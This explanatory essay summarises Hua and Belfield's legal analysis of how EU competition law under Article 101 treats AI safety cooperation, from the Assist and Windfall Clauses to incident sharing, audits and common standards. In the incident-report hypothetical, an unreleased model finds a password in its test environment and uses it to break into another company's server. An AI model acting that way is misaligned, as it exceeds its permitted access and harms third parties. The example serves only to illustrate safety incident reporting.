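# Shin-Shin Hua's Analysis of AI Safety Agreements Under EU Article 101

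## Article 101 and the question Hua and Belfield asked

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. It covers price-fixing cartels, deals to divide up markets, and many milder arrangements between rivals. It applies to every industry, including artificial intelligence, where it creates an unusual difficulty because many people who study AI's risks want rival companies to cooperate more.

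Some researchers fear that companies will race to build very powerful AI. The first to succeed could gain enormous wealth and influence, so each has a motive to cut back on safety testing, transparency or anything else that takes time. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. Researchers have therefore proposed that competitors share information about accidents, agree on common standards, or even promise to stop competing at a critical stage. Competition law, however, rests on the premise that companies serve the public best when none of them knows what the others will do next, because the uncertainty pushes them to cut prices and improve their products. An agreement that relieves a company of the fear of being overtaken also removes some of that uncertainty.

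In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield asked how far AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking Article 101. Hua was a research affiliate and Belfield a research associate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER, Hua is a competition lawyer who has represented clients before the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority. Belfield worked on policy towards advanced AI and catastrophic risk.

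The paper reads like advice to a client, explaining the purpose and legal risks of fourteen forms of cooperation and how to reduce those risks. Two of them concern a future in which "transformative AI" is close, meaning AI that could change society and the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. One is the Assist Clause, OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence and to help it instead. The other is the Windfall Clause, a promise to redistribute profits above some threshold. Companies could adopt the other twelve now, including information exchange, auditing and common standards.

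Hua and Belfield assume that competition law should remain in place and that safety cooperation should succeed. They do not ask whether competition law is on balance good or bad for AI governance, or try to measure how willing companies are to cooperate. They also leave out most of the EU rules on mergers, state aid and the abuse of a dominant position, so an arrangement that passes their test could still be unlawful on other grounds.

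Within those limits, Hua and Belfield's answer is mostly reassuring. They argue that EU competition law should not be "an insurmountable obstacle" to cooperation that is really about safety, and that easy design changes often remove much of the risk. Their answer is least reassuring where the whole point of the cooperation is to reduce competition. They concede that some proposals are hard to redesign, such as a company carrying out an Assist Clause late in the development of transformative AI, which might eliminate a large part of the remaining competition. For such cases, they recommend specialist legal advice.

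### What Article 101(1) prohibits

The first paragraph of Article 101, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, prohibits arrangements that "have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". Its examples include price fixing and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which include a pact to hold back a technology.

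Article 101 applies to "undertakings", meaning any person or body that offers goods or services on a market. A non-profit body also counts if private companies supply the same kind of goods or services, or could. Hua and Belfield think EU law would probably treat the Partnership on AI as an undertaking, although it is a non-profit association whose members include academic groups and campaigning organisations as well as technology companies. A breach requires at least two independent undertakings. A parent company and its subsidiary count as one, so Article 101 does not apply when Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind agree on a safety policy between themselves.

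Article 101 also requires some form of coordination, which the law defines very broadly. An agreement exists as soon as two undertakings share an intention to behave in a particular way on the market. It doesn't have to be signed or binding, and courts have treated informal understandings and gentlemen's agreements as agreements. Article 101(1) also covers the "concerted practice", which is coordination that falls short of an agreement but replaces the risks of competition with cooperation. Decisions by trade associations count too, and a chart in Oxford University Press' *EU competition law* includes non-binding recommendations among them if the members normally comply. A safety standard that every member of an association follows could therefore count as coordination even if it is called voluntary.

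An agreement can be unlawful before anyone carries it out. Hua and Belfield cite a cartel case about candle wax, in which the EU's General Court held that it was enough for the companies to have reached a common will on prices. The Commission did not have to show that any price had gone up. Partial or conditional deals that companies strike on the way to a final agreement can count as well. This matters for AI safety because many proposals have the form "if AI reaches a certain level, we will all do X". Companies that agree on such a plan take on the legal risk the day they agree, even if AI takes ten years to reach that level or never does. If they do carry the plan out, the Commission can treat the original promise and the later conduct as one continuous infringement, which makes the infringement longer and the fine larger.

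Article 101 does not cover a company that decides independently, even if it reads a rival's announcement and adapts its own plans. Parallel behaviour is also not enough for a breach if there is no evidence of communication and the ordinary working of the market explains it. Much of the practical advice in *AI & Antitrust* rests on this point: a company can publish its own safety commitment but should not contact competitors to urge them to adopt it. However, public statements can themselves be a means of coordination. In an investigation of container shipping lines, the Commission took the preliminary view that carriers could breach Article 101(1) by publicly announcing future price increases, even with no direct contact between them. A preliminary view carries less authority than a finding of infringement, but it suggests that companies may face risk if they publish safety commitments to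 influence their rivals.

Article 101 applies only if two further conditions are met, but a large AI company can rarely avoid it on either ground. The arrangement must be capable of affecting trade between member states, which an agreement between leading developers usually is because the markets for AI products tend to be global. The restriction must also be appreciable, which excludes arrangements with a trivial effect on the market. Defining that market can be hard when the product is still in development or does not exist yet, though an authority does not have to define it in every Article 101 case.

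Most of the argument concerns the remaining words, "object or effect". A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effect on the market. Standard examples are fixing prices, limiting output and paying a competitor to delay a product. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if the evidence shows that it harms competition appreciably.

Suppose two companies run ferries between the same two ports. If they agree to charge the same fare, the agreement is a restriction by object, even if they can show that fares stayed low or that passengers never noticed. If they agree to share a repair yard, the agreement may well be harmless, since each still sets its own fares and timetable. An authority that objects to the yard would have to examine the market. The agreement could be a restriction by effect if the two companies carry nearly all the passengers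 on the route and repairs make up so much of their costs that sharing a yard leaves them little to compete on.

Companies can make a safety argument more easily in an effect case, because they can dispute that the agreement harms competition. In an object case they can rely only on the exemption, and they start at a serious disadvantage.

### The exemption in Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it does enough good. Article 101(3) sets four conditions, and the agreement must meet all of them:

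1. It must improve the production or distribution of goods, or promote technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction must be indispensable to the benefit. If some realistic and less restrictive means would achieve the same thing, the exemption fails.
4. The agreement must not give the companies the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

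Hua and Belfield explain that to meet the first condition, the companies must show what the gain is, how the agreement causes it, how likely and how large it is, and when it will arrive. Under the second, the improvement in safety must outweigh whatever consumers lose through higher prices or lower output. Under the third, the companies must explain why none of them could have achieved the same gain alone. For the fourth, the Commission looks at the remaining rivals and at whether newcomers could realistically enter on a significant scale.

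An AI safety agreement fits this test badly because its benefit may be a catastrophe that does not happen, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely or how large that catastrophe would be. The third condition raises a different problem. The argument from racing explains why one company cannot act alone, since its rivals would overtake it. But the argument supports only as much restriction as the race makes necessary, and the companies would have to show how much that is.

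Under the EU's enforcement statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (EUR-Lex, 2003), whoever alleges a breach of Article 101 must prove it, while companies that claim the exemption must prove that they meet its conditions. (The regulation refers to Article 101 by its old number, Article 81.) Even a restriction by object can in theory qualify for the exemption, but such arguments seldom succeed.

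The regulation also removed the need for prior approval. An agreement is lawful if it satisfies the four conditions and unlawful if it does not, whether or not anyone has ruled on it. Companies therefore judge their own agreements and bear the risk of judging wrongly. Article 10 allows the Commission to declare that the prohibition does not apply to an agreement, but only on its own initiative and where the EU public interest requires it. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, sought a US antitrust waiver in 2026 so that AI companies could coordinate, Constantin (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe "has nobody to ask".

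The exemption described so far is an individual one, in which the companies defend a single agreement on its facts. A block exemption is a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements in advance. An agreement in that category that meets the conditions is automatically valid, so the companies don't have to argue for its benefits. The block exemption that matters most for AI laboratories covers joint research and development. In the version that applied in 2021, companies working on improvements to existing technology could rely on it only if their combined market share was no more than 25%, a ceiling that leading developers might well exceed. The Commission can also withdraw the exemption from an agreement whose effects prove incompatible with Article 101(3).

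In a footnote, Hua and Belfield mention one other way an agreement might avoid the Article 101 prohibition. In *Wouters*, a 2002 case about the Dutch bar, the EU's Court of Justice held that a professional rule fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. They do not pursue this argument because the rule in that case had a public-law character that a private promise between AI companies would lack.

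### Who the rule reaches and what a breach costs

Most leading AI companies are American, but Article 101 can apply to an agreement between them even if they sign it in the United States and it doesn't mention Europe. The European Commission can act against conduct abroad if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU, or if the companies put the agreement into practice there. It can also hold a foreign parent company liable for an infringement by its European subsidiary. Since AI markets are likely to be global and the big developers have European subsidiaries, Hua and Belfield largely assume that the EU would have jurisdiction.

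Each company that breaches Article 101 can be fined up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. The largest fine Hua and Belfield cite is the €4.3 billion the Commission imposed on Google in 2018 over its Android operating system. That fine was for abuse of dominance, not an agreement between rivals, but the same ceiling applies to both.

Hua and Belfield consider and reject the idea that a rich company could treat the fine as a price worth paying to prevent a disaster, because the fine is not the only consequence. Under Article 101(2), a prohibited agreement is automatically void, so a company that kept its side of an unlawful safety pact could not go to court when a rival broke it. This is a serious defect in a pact meant to provide mutual assurance. The Commission can also order the companies to stop, which would end the agreement's protection however much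 they were willing to pay. Under Regulation 1/2003, it can enforce such an order with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and in urgent cases it can impose interim measures before it has finished investigating.

Anyone harmed by the breach can also sue for damages in a national court, and the sums can exceed any fine. Hua and Belfield give the example of a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a Commission decision that had imposed no fine. The £14 billion is the amount the claimants sought, and is little guide to what a court would award.

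Companies also can't count on keeping an agreement secret. The Commission monitors markets itself, but Hua and Belfield put more weight on complaints from competitors, which prompted many of its investigations, including those of Google and Microsoft. A laboratory that had fallen behind in the race would have a motive to complain about an agreement among the leaders, and it would also have evidence if it had attended the early talks.

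These enforcement powers may change. Between July and October 2025, the Commission consulted the public on options for revising the regulation (European Commission, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*). Hua and Belfield later asked whether the law would stay enforceable as AI develops. In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a post for the legal site Verfassungsblog, they concluded that it would in many scenarios, but that enforcement would probably weaken if development were very fast or if companies could use advanced AI to hide what they were doing. Their 2023 conference paper, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, offers the framework as a tool for "anticipatory governance", which means preparing the law before the technology arrives.

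## Agreements to stop, slow or withhold AI

Four of the fourteen forms of cooperation in *AI & Antitrust* would limit what companies build, sell or publish. They are the Assist Clause, the Windfall Clause, giving rivals advance notice of a release, and norms that forbid publishing dangerous research. Hua and Belfield spend the most time on the Assist Clause, under which a company would stop competing with a project that is close to success and help it instead. In its Charter, OpenAI says it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

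It is no longer clear that OpenAI would keep this promise. *Our principles* (2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, omits the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the clause was still in the Charter, unchanged, two months later, and Altman's statement does not mention withdrawing it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Such a joint pause would raise many of the same legal questions.

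### When separate promises become an agreement

OpenAI's promise is a unilateral statement, so on its own it falls outside Article 101(1). The risk arises when competitors reply with public promises. Each new promise makes it easier to predict how a rival will behave late in the race, and the Commission could treat the exchange of announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding. Hua and Belfield base this point on the container shipping investigation, but their main text presents the Commission's preliminary view as a firm ruling.

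A real case would probably depend on evidence of contact or persuasion. A company would struggle to show that it had copied a rival's promise independently if its executives had discussed the idea with that rival beforehand. A public appeal, like the call for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), could also look like an invitation to coordinate.

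Carrying out the promise can be a separate breach. In an appendix, Hua and Belfield list thirteen ways to carry it out. A company could merge with the leading developer, form a joint venture with it, or give it computing power cheaply or for free. It could also slow its own research, move its researchers to other work, or send them home on paid leave. The EU's merger rules cover large mergers, as well as joint ventures that operate as lasting, independent businesses. Article 101 governs joint ventures that only do research, which Hua and Belfield prefer because they face lighter scrutiny.

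A company that decides independently to slow down can still fall under the prohibition if it asks the leading developer when to stop or which teams to move. If the clause influences employees to resign, a regulator could also argue that it indirectly restricts competition.

If the original promises already formed an unlawful agreement, the Commission could treat them and the later conduct as a "single and continuous infringement". It would have to show that there was an overall plan with a common objective, that each company meant to contribute to it, and that each company knew what the others were doing, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

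Suppose three laboratories agree in 2027 to adopt Assist Clauses. One slows its research in 2031, another gives computing power to the leading developer in 2032, and the third does nothing. The Commission could treat these events as one infringement lasting from 2027 to 2032, and the third laboratory could be liable for what the other two did while it was part of the plan. The five-year time limit on fines would start only when the infringement ended, so the Commission could still fine the laboratories for the 2027 agreement several years later. Each laboratory would face one fine instead of several, but usually a larger one, with wider exposure to damages claims.

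Hua and Belfield suggest that companies could weaken the link by leaving each other free to decide how to carry out the promise and never discussing the rules for doing so. They think this may be more practical than avoiding all coordination on the goal, since companies may need to know that others have taken on the same obligation. But they warn against coordinating on the goal when they discuss the promises themselves. Their advice may limit the consequences of an unlawful agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement lawful.

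### Joint research with the leading developer

Hua and Belfield treat a company's open help to the leading developer as a research and development agreement between competitors. They first define the affected market in two ways. If transformative AI arrives suddenly and creates a completely new demand, it has no existing market, and an authority would ask who else could still develop it. If it arrives through gradual improvements to AI systems already on sale, the companies' shares of today's market also matter. Hua and Belfield expect something in between, so they analyse the agreement under both definitions. Companies that already sell general-purpose AI would find it hard to argue that their next system doesn't replace any existing product.

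On the gradual view, the 25% limit in the 2010 block exemption applies to the companies' combined share of the existing market. If the leading developer has 20% and the company that wants to help it has 10%, their combined share is 30% and the exemption is not available. With shares of 14% and 10%, they would be under the limit. They would have to stay under the limit in both licensing income from the existing technology and sales of products that use it. Exceeding the limit does not make the agreement unlawful, but the companies then have to defend it on its own merits.

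If the research creates a completely new demand, the exemption covers the whole research period and the seven years after the product first reaches the market. A project that took four years would have about eleven years of protection. The companies still could not limit output or sales, or restrict each other's research in unrelated fields. They also could not eliminate effective competition in innovation, which might happen if every company able to build transformative AI joined the leading developer.

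The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) replaced the 2010 exemption and kept the 25% market-share limit for competitors, the seven-year rule and the requirement that all partners have full access to the results. It gave companies more flexibility in calculating their market shares. According to Steptoe's *Horizontal agreements revised rules enter into force in the EEA*, they can use research spending or capabilities where sales figures are not available.

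The access requirement fits the Assist Clause poorly. A company might stop competing so that one careful project could finish, but the block exemption would apply only if the leading developer gave that company access to the finished technology, at least for further research.

Without the block exemption, the outcome under Article 101(1) depends on how much competition the agreement removes. Hua and Belfield see the greatest danger where both companies could build transformative AI independently, they are close to launching it, and no other serious rivals remain. The danger is much smaller if neither company could succeed alone, because they would not have competed anyway. In the existing market, a combined share above roughly 40% to 50% may cause concern, particularly if the two companies are each other's closest competitors. The threat of new entrants could reduce that concern, but Hua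 and Belfield think the cost of entry will probably be too high.

### Proving that less racing means more safety

An agreement that restricts competition would need an individual exemption under Article 101(3). For Hua and Belfield, the benefit would be more thoroughly tested transformative AI. Competition authorities normally assume that rivalry makes products better and safer, so the companies would have to prove that it has the opposite effect in their industry.

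Hua and Belfield compare the safety benefits of such an agreement with an example from the Commission's guidelines, in which two engineering companies pool their research on a fuel-saving car component. Engineers can measure the fuel saved, but nobody can run the AI race both with and without the agreement to compare the accidents. A theoretical model of racing is unlikely to be sufficient evidence. When Mastercard claimed that its fees created efficiencies, the Commission rejected "general references to economic theory" that lacked supporting facts and data. However, the companies would not need to prove the benefits with certainty. In *GlaxoSmithKline*, the Court of Justice accepted that the question may be whether an agreement is more likely than not to make appreciable advantages possible.

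Hua and Belfield suggest that the companies could also cite ordinary cost savings, such as those from combining complementary skills. These savings are easier to prove, but they have little to do with why the companies would make the agreement, and they would have to outweigh the loss of a major competitor.

Two other conditions narrow the argument. The agreement must be indispensable, which it is not if more monitoring or auditing would achieve the same safety. The benefit must also reach the consumers whom the restriction affects. Hua and Belfield take these to be the eventual users of the technology. On that reading, the companies could not justify the agreement mainly by the protection it gives people who never use the technology, even though a catastrophe would harm those people too.

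The last condition, that the agreement must not eliminate competition, creates what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22". The more competition an agreement preserves, the more likely it is to be lawful, but the less it slows the race. Suppose six laboratories are close to building transformative AI. If two of them cooperate, the agreement has a better chance of being lawful because four competitors remain, but the two still have to worry about those competitors. If all six cooperate, the race ends, but the agreement fails the condition because it eliminates competition.

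Hua and Belfield recommend enough cooperation to dampen the race while leaving enough competition to satisfy the law. They expect that some companies would refuse to join anyway. But those companies would help the legal case only if they were viable competitors, which means they might overtake the group. A partial agreement could still do some good if the pressure to cut corners falls steadily as companies leave the race, but it would do very little if one close rival is enough to make everyone hurry. Hua and Belfield offer no evidence on which is true.

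The proposed remedies preserve the clause's purpose to different degrees. Acting alone is legally the safest course, and it lets a company keep its promise to stop competing. But the company has to give up most of its promise to assist, because it can hardly help another company without talking to it. It also can't seek private assurance that its rivals will also stop competing.

Cooperating early reduces the legal risk because the companies are further from launching competing products. But OpenAI's clause would typically take effect late, when another project is expected to succeed within about two years and the legal risk is greatest. With an earlier trigger, OpenAI would have to choose which project to help before anyone knew which one would lead.

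Moving staff to safety work keeps more of the Assist Clause's original idea, which OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described as helping other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". Hua and Belfield think the companies could defend such a move under Article 101(3) more easily than mass dismissals, because safety research brings a direct benefit. But if the company agrees the move with the leading developer, the agreement still removes a competitor's research effort, and the safety gains must concern transformative AI itself. Hua and Belfield concede that leaving enough competition to satisfy the law "contradicts the Assist Clause's main objective". Their remedies make parts of the clause legally safer to carry out but don't remove that conflict.

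### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause carries much less risk because under it companies would give away money but keep competing. They would give only once their profits reached a very high threshold, such as $1 trillion or 1% of the world's economic output. If a company made the promise to a charitable trust that did not itself sell goods or services, Article 101 would not apply.

But companies might want to know that their rivals would sign too. Hua and Belfield call this an "agreement to agree". It could restrict competition if companies held back sales to stay below the threshold, but Hua and Belfield consider this risk low. A regulator would have to show that the effect was likely, which would be hard when the threshold is so remote. Companies could reduce the risk further by sharing only the profit above the threshold, in steps, so that growth would still be profitable.

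### Advance notice, publication bans and the Irish beef case

The remaining two proposals carry more legal risk because competitors might use them to agree not to release something. Hua and Belfield warn that such an agreement could be a restriction by object. In a footnote, they cite a case about Irish beef that shows a good reason for an agreement may not help much.

Ireland had more beef slaughtering capacity than it needed, and a study for the government and the industry recommended a large cut in the number of processors. The ten main processors, with about 93% of the market, planned to remove a quarter of the capacity. Those that stayed would compensate those that left, which would close their plants and stay out of Irish beef processing for two years.

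The processors argued that they wanted to make the industry more competitive and that consumers would not suffer. The European Court of Justice (2008), in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd*, held that the plan was a restriction by object. Even if the companies had only wanted to solve a crisis in their industry, their intention was irrelevant under the prohibition and could count only towards an exemption. The time limits on the restrictions did not change this finding. The CCPC, Ireland's competition authority, reports in *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011) that the processors later withdrew their claim for an exemption, so the agreement remained prohibited.

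The same reasoning would apply to AI companies that agreed to delay a dangerous product. They could not escape the prohibition by showing that they meant to prevent a disaster or that the delay was temporary. The ruling also suggests that Hua and Belfield may be too lenient about some versions of the Assist Clause. They mostly examine it as joint research, which an authority would normally judge by its effects. An agreement that one developer will simply stop competing looks more like the beef plan, which the European Court of Justice condemned because it encouraged competitors to withdraw.

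The beef plan also levied €2 for each animal up to a processor's usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. The Court found that the higher charge discouraged processors from growing. A badly designed Windfall Clause could have a similar effect, although a charge on enormous profits affects a company's decision to sell one more unit much less directly.

Advance notice, which Hua and Belfield call a "heads-up", means telling competitors about research or a product before releasing it, so that they can raise safety concerns. The idea came from OpenAI's experience with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. When deciding how to release the model, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would soon publish similar systems, and it later urged laboratories to experiment with better communication.

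The notice may reveal a company's future plans, which are more sensitive than its past results. It also gives competitors a chance to agree on a delay. If a rival objects and the company releases the product anyway, there is probably no agreement to limit output, but the exchange of information may still be unlawful. To defend the practice under Article 101(3), Hua and Belfield would argue that it keeps dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists. They advise against arguing that it builds trust between laboratories, because that benefit is too speculative. Either argument could fail if an independent body could review the material instead.

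Publication norms range from advice to bans. Voluntary guidance on how to assess a risky paper will usually be lawful, and a journal or conference that sets its own policy is probably outside Article 101(1). A rule agreed among competitors that forbids certain releases is more likely to fall within it, since the rule may limit output or production. Some companies could also use such a rule against their rivals, because it is hard to tell dangerous research from harmless research.

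The comparison with beef works best when the ban covers a product that a company would otherwise sell. It is weaker for a research paper, which a company may give away for free, though Article 101(1) also lists limits on technical development. Hua and Belfield therefore say that a ban "may" be a restriction by object. Under Article 101(3), the ban's defenders would have to explain why the researchers could not publish a redacted version or share the full paper with a trusted group. They would also have to show that secrecy benefits users more than it harms them, which is harder to measure than a product feature such as a fire alarm's battery life.

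## Sharing safety information, auditing and common standards

The other ten forms of cooperation in *AI & Antitrust* leave each company free to decide what to build and when to release it. In seven of them, companies learn about one another's work: mutual monitoring, shared red-teaming, incident sharing, compute accounting, staff secondments, third-party audits and bug bounties. The remaining three (benchmarks, audit trails and secure enclaves) involve common technical standards. As a remedy, Hua and Belfield most often suggest putting an independent body between the rivals.

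### What makes shared information risky

Companies that know one another's costs and plans can settle into similar behaviour without agreeing on it. Cartel members can also use this information to check whether anyone is cheating. Hua and Belfield say the risk is higher if the information is confidential, concerns one identifiable company, is recent, or reveals future plans. The risk also rises if the companies together hold a large share of the market, and the likely threshold is about 10%. The Commission has generally treated data more than a year old as historic, though AI data probably ages much faster.

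Nearly all of these factors count against sharing safety information, because a warning about a dangerous model is most useful when it is detailed, arrives quickly and comes from a leading developer.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) replaced the 2011 guidelines that Hua and Belfield used. The Commission does not generally regard non-confidential technical issues that concern a whole industry, such as standards or "health and safety matters", as commercially sensitive. A general method for testing whether a model deceives its users could fit that description. But the Commission lists exchanges that have counted as restrictions by object, including those about future commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Hua and Belfield argue that AI companies compete on responsible development. If they are right,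 a laboratory may be revealing such a characteristic when it tells its rivals which safeguards its next model will have.

In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the AI case, manufacturers who expect stricter environmental rules meet to prepare their lobbying and compare the environmental performance of their existing products. This is lawful if the data are historical and reveal nobody's plans. If the manufacturers also discuss future products, they may reach an understanding that none of them will do better than the law requires, which would be a restriction by object. AI laboratories that compare test results could reach a similar understanding about how little testing is enough.

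The Court of Justice of the European Union made the position stricter in *Banco BPN*, a 2024 case about Portuguese banks. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging data monthly for more than ten years. The data included each bank's lending volumes and planned changes to its credit spreads, the margin it charges over its own cost of borrowing. The authority did not allege that the banks had fixed prices or divided up customers. The Court explained in *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024) that exchanging information can by itself be a restriction by object if the information is confidential and strategic. Information is strategic if it may reveal, alone or combined with known facts, how a company intends to act on something it competes over. The Court left it to the Portuguese court to apply this test to the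 banks.

The law firm Noerr, in *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025), complained that the ruling adds to companies' uncertainty. How far the ruling applies beyond banking is debatable. Its operative part, which Wingerter (2024) reproduces in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung*, concerns a reciprocal monthly exchange in concentrated markets with barriers to entry. Frontier AI has few leading developers and high entry costs, but a single warning about a dangerous fault is very different from a monthly exchange of pricing plans.

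The ruling makes one part of the 2021 analysis look too mild. Hua and Belfield discuss monitoring mainly for its effects on the market, and warn about restrictions by object only when discussing advance notice of releases and publication bans. A laboratory that regularly shows rivals its confidential research plans could now be accused of a restriction by object, even if nobody agrees to delay anything. The 10% threshold would not protect the laboratory, because it does not apply to such restrictions.

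A safety purpose can still help companies before they reach the exemption. According to the European Commission, they can have an exchange assessed by its effects, rather than treated as a restriction of competition by object, if they show benefits that are specific to the exchange and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about its harm.

### One incident report, sent in two ways

Suppose a laboratory is testing an unreleased model in March. The model finds a password in its test environment and uses it to break into another company's server. The laboratory's internal report describes the failure, the training method the laboratory suspects caused it, the computing power used, and a fix that will delay the release from May to July.

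The laboratory emails this report to its two closest rivals. The report is confidential, concerns one company, is a few days old and contains a future release date. The rivals now know they have two extra months before a competing product appears. Article 101(1) can apply even if they don't reply or promise anything, because the law presumes that a company takes account of sensitive information it receives from a competitor unless it publicly distances itself or reports the disclosure to the authorities. The laboratory could argue that the warning made everyone safer, but sharing the release date and the computing figures was not indispensable because they added nothing to the warning.

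Now suppose the laboratory sends the report to an independent body that collects incidents from eight developers. The body removes the names, dates, computing figures and training details. It then tells all developers that three of the eight have seen models find and use passwords during testing, and advises removing working passwords from test environments. The rivals can act on the advice immediately without learning whose release will be late. Hua and Belfield recommend this kind of arrangement. They add that if the information gives its recipients a real commercial advantage, the body should be open to every developer that wants to join.

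Aggregating data gives less protection against collusion when there are few companies. In one example, the European Commission warns that even aggregated figures could help companies collude when three of them hold 80% of a stable, concentrated market and exchange cost data. Aggregation can also remove the detail engineers need most, which here might be the training method suspected of causing the fault. In another of the Commission's examples, medicine producers facing shortages may exchange additional sensitive data if that is strictly indispensable, provided that they document the exchange and stop when the shortage is no longer urgent. An AI incident body could perhaps release the training method on similar terms until developers had fixed the fault.

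The laboratory could also publish the report. Hua and Belfield say public incident reports should not create any competition risk, which is slightly too strong under the 2023 guidelines. In a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry, companies may be restricting competition if they keep publishing information that has no apparent use to consumers, such as their research costs. A report of a dangerous failure is much easier to defend than regular updates on spending on computing power.

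### Monitoring by rivals and by outsiders

Under mutual monitoring, one laboratory inspects another's development work to check that it is not neglecting safety. Hua and Belfield think this will often fail the indispensability condition, because an independent research institute could do the same inspection and would have no competing product to improve with what it learned. The companies would need a good reason to use a rival instead. Competitors may be the only ones with the necessary skills, in which case contracts and practical safeguards should restrict what the inspecting company learns and how it uses that information.

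The European Commission still applies this reasoning to cost benchmarking, where exchanging individual companies' figures is generally not indispensable if an anonymous ranking would serve. An AI audit is harder to replace with a ranking, however, because it is meant to find out whether a particular company is behaving safely.

Shared red-teaming, in which outside experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, is easier to defend. The attackers may have to reveal something about their own technology to explain how they exposed a fault. Hua and Belfield think the companies can manage this risk, even without a third party, if they share only what is necessary and use a "clean team". The 2023 guidelines also recommend clean teams, which are small groups of employees who have no role in commercial operations and work under strict confidentiality rules.

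Compute accounting, in which laboratories record the computing power used in major projects and share what they learn about measuring it, is riskier. Computing power is one of a laboratory's main costs, and even old figures may indicate where its research is going. Laboratories can discuss measurement methods more safely than they can disclose how much computing power they used. If they need the usage figures, a third party should aggregate them.

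Using an auditor lowers the competition-law risk only if the auditor does not pass one laboratory's secrets to another. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped to run a cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals it did not sell. In 2008 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's finding that the consultancy had itself broken competition law. An AI auditor that carried research plans from one laboratory to another could be liable on the same principle. Under the 2023 guidelines, the laboratory that supplied the plans would also be liable if it had agreed to the transfer, even tacitly, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The laboratory would not be liable if it neither knew of the transfer nor had reason to expect it.

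AI companies can pay for the audits as long as the auditor works independently. But if customers come to expect an audit certificate, an auditor that serves only one association's members could shut other developers out of the market. Hua and Belfield therefore want admission rules that are objective, clear and the same for everyone.

### Secondments and bug bounties

When a company lends an engineer to a rival, the two companies can hardly avoid exchanging sensitive information, because the engineer sees the host's research plans and brings knowledge from their own employer. Hua and Belfield suggest that the exchange could still fall outside Article 101(1) as an "ancillary restraint", a restriction that is necessary to carry out a larger, lawful agreement. The companies would then not have to weigh the exchange's benefits against its harms.

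Under this strict test, the larger agreement, such as a joint safety project, must itself be lawful, and the exchange must be directly related to it. The project must be impossible without the exchange, not just harder or less likely to succeed. The exchange must also be no broader and last no longer than the project requires. A laboratory might meet the test if the engineer knows how to run a piece of safety equipment that both companies are building. The exchange would probably fail if its purpose were simply to build trust between the two companies' staff.

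Staff on a lawful secondment can still disclose sensitive information in casual conversation. Hua and Belfield recommend competition law training, confidentiality terms and seating secondees away from the sales team, but they doubt that these measures can prevent every leak. They suggest that a body such as the Partnership on AI could instead send its own staff into laboratories and report on how trustworthy the laboratories' work is. This would replace a secondment meant to provide assurance, but it would not supply the extra engineers that a joint project may need.

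Bug bounties, payments to people who find faults in a system, usually carry little risk. A student who reports a flaw in a company's public model has no trade secrets to exchange. The risk arises when the bounty hunter works for a competitor, or a company that could realistically become one soon, and explains the flaw by describing their employer's confidential systems. Hua and Belfield think even this exchange might qualify for the exemption if the hunter reveals no more than necessary.

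### Benchmarks, audit trails and secure enclaves

EU competition law generally treats technical standards favourably, and they can make products safer and easier to compare. A benchmark typically combines test data with a performance target. An audit trail logs the steps an AI system takes in operation, and sometimes its design and testing. A secure enclave is a protected hardware and software environment in which a program can run in isolation. An AI developer and a chip company that work on an enclave together may not be competitors, and the law usually treats such cooperation favourably. But an agreement among AI developers on how to use enclaves is a standard between competitors.

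Standards can still do harm. Developers tend to improve what a benchmark measures, so whoever designs it can influence the direction of competition. An audit-trail standard that accepted only one company's logging software would needlessly exclude alternatives that worked equally well.

A standard is generally safe if it does not risk creating market power, for instance because it is voluntary and competes with other voluntary standards. If it could create market power, it can still stay outside Article 101(1) by meeting four conditions, which Hua and Belfield take from the 2011 guidelines:

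1. Members are free to develop other standards and products that do not comply with the agreed one.
2. All competitors in the affected markets can take part fairly in choosing the standard.
3. The process is open and transparent, and it allocates voting rights by an objective and non-discriminatory procedure.
4. Everyone has access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

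A standard that fails a condition may still pass the ordinary Article 101 test.

Hua and Belfield apply the conditions to the Partnership on AI. They expect any standard it leads to risk creating market power because its members are so large. The Partnership does well on most conditions. Members may ignore its recommendations, anyone can read them online, and outsiders can comment during a public consultation. It was weak on transparency in 2021, because it had no formal vote and outsiders could not easily see what became of their comments. Hua and Belfield advised it to publish its procedure, as the engineering association IEEE does. The IEEE also has formal voting and a right of appeal.

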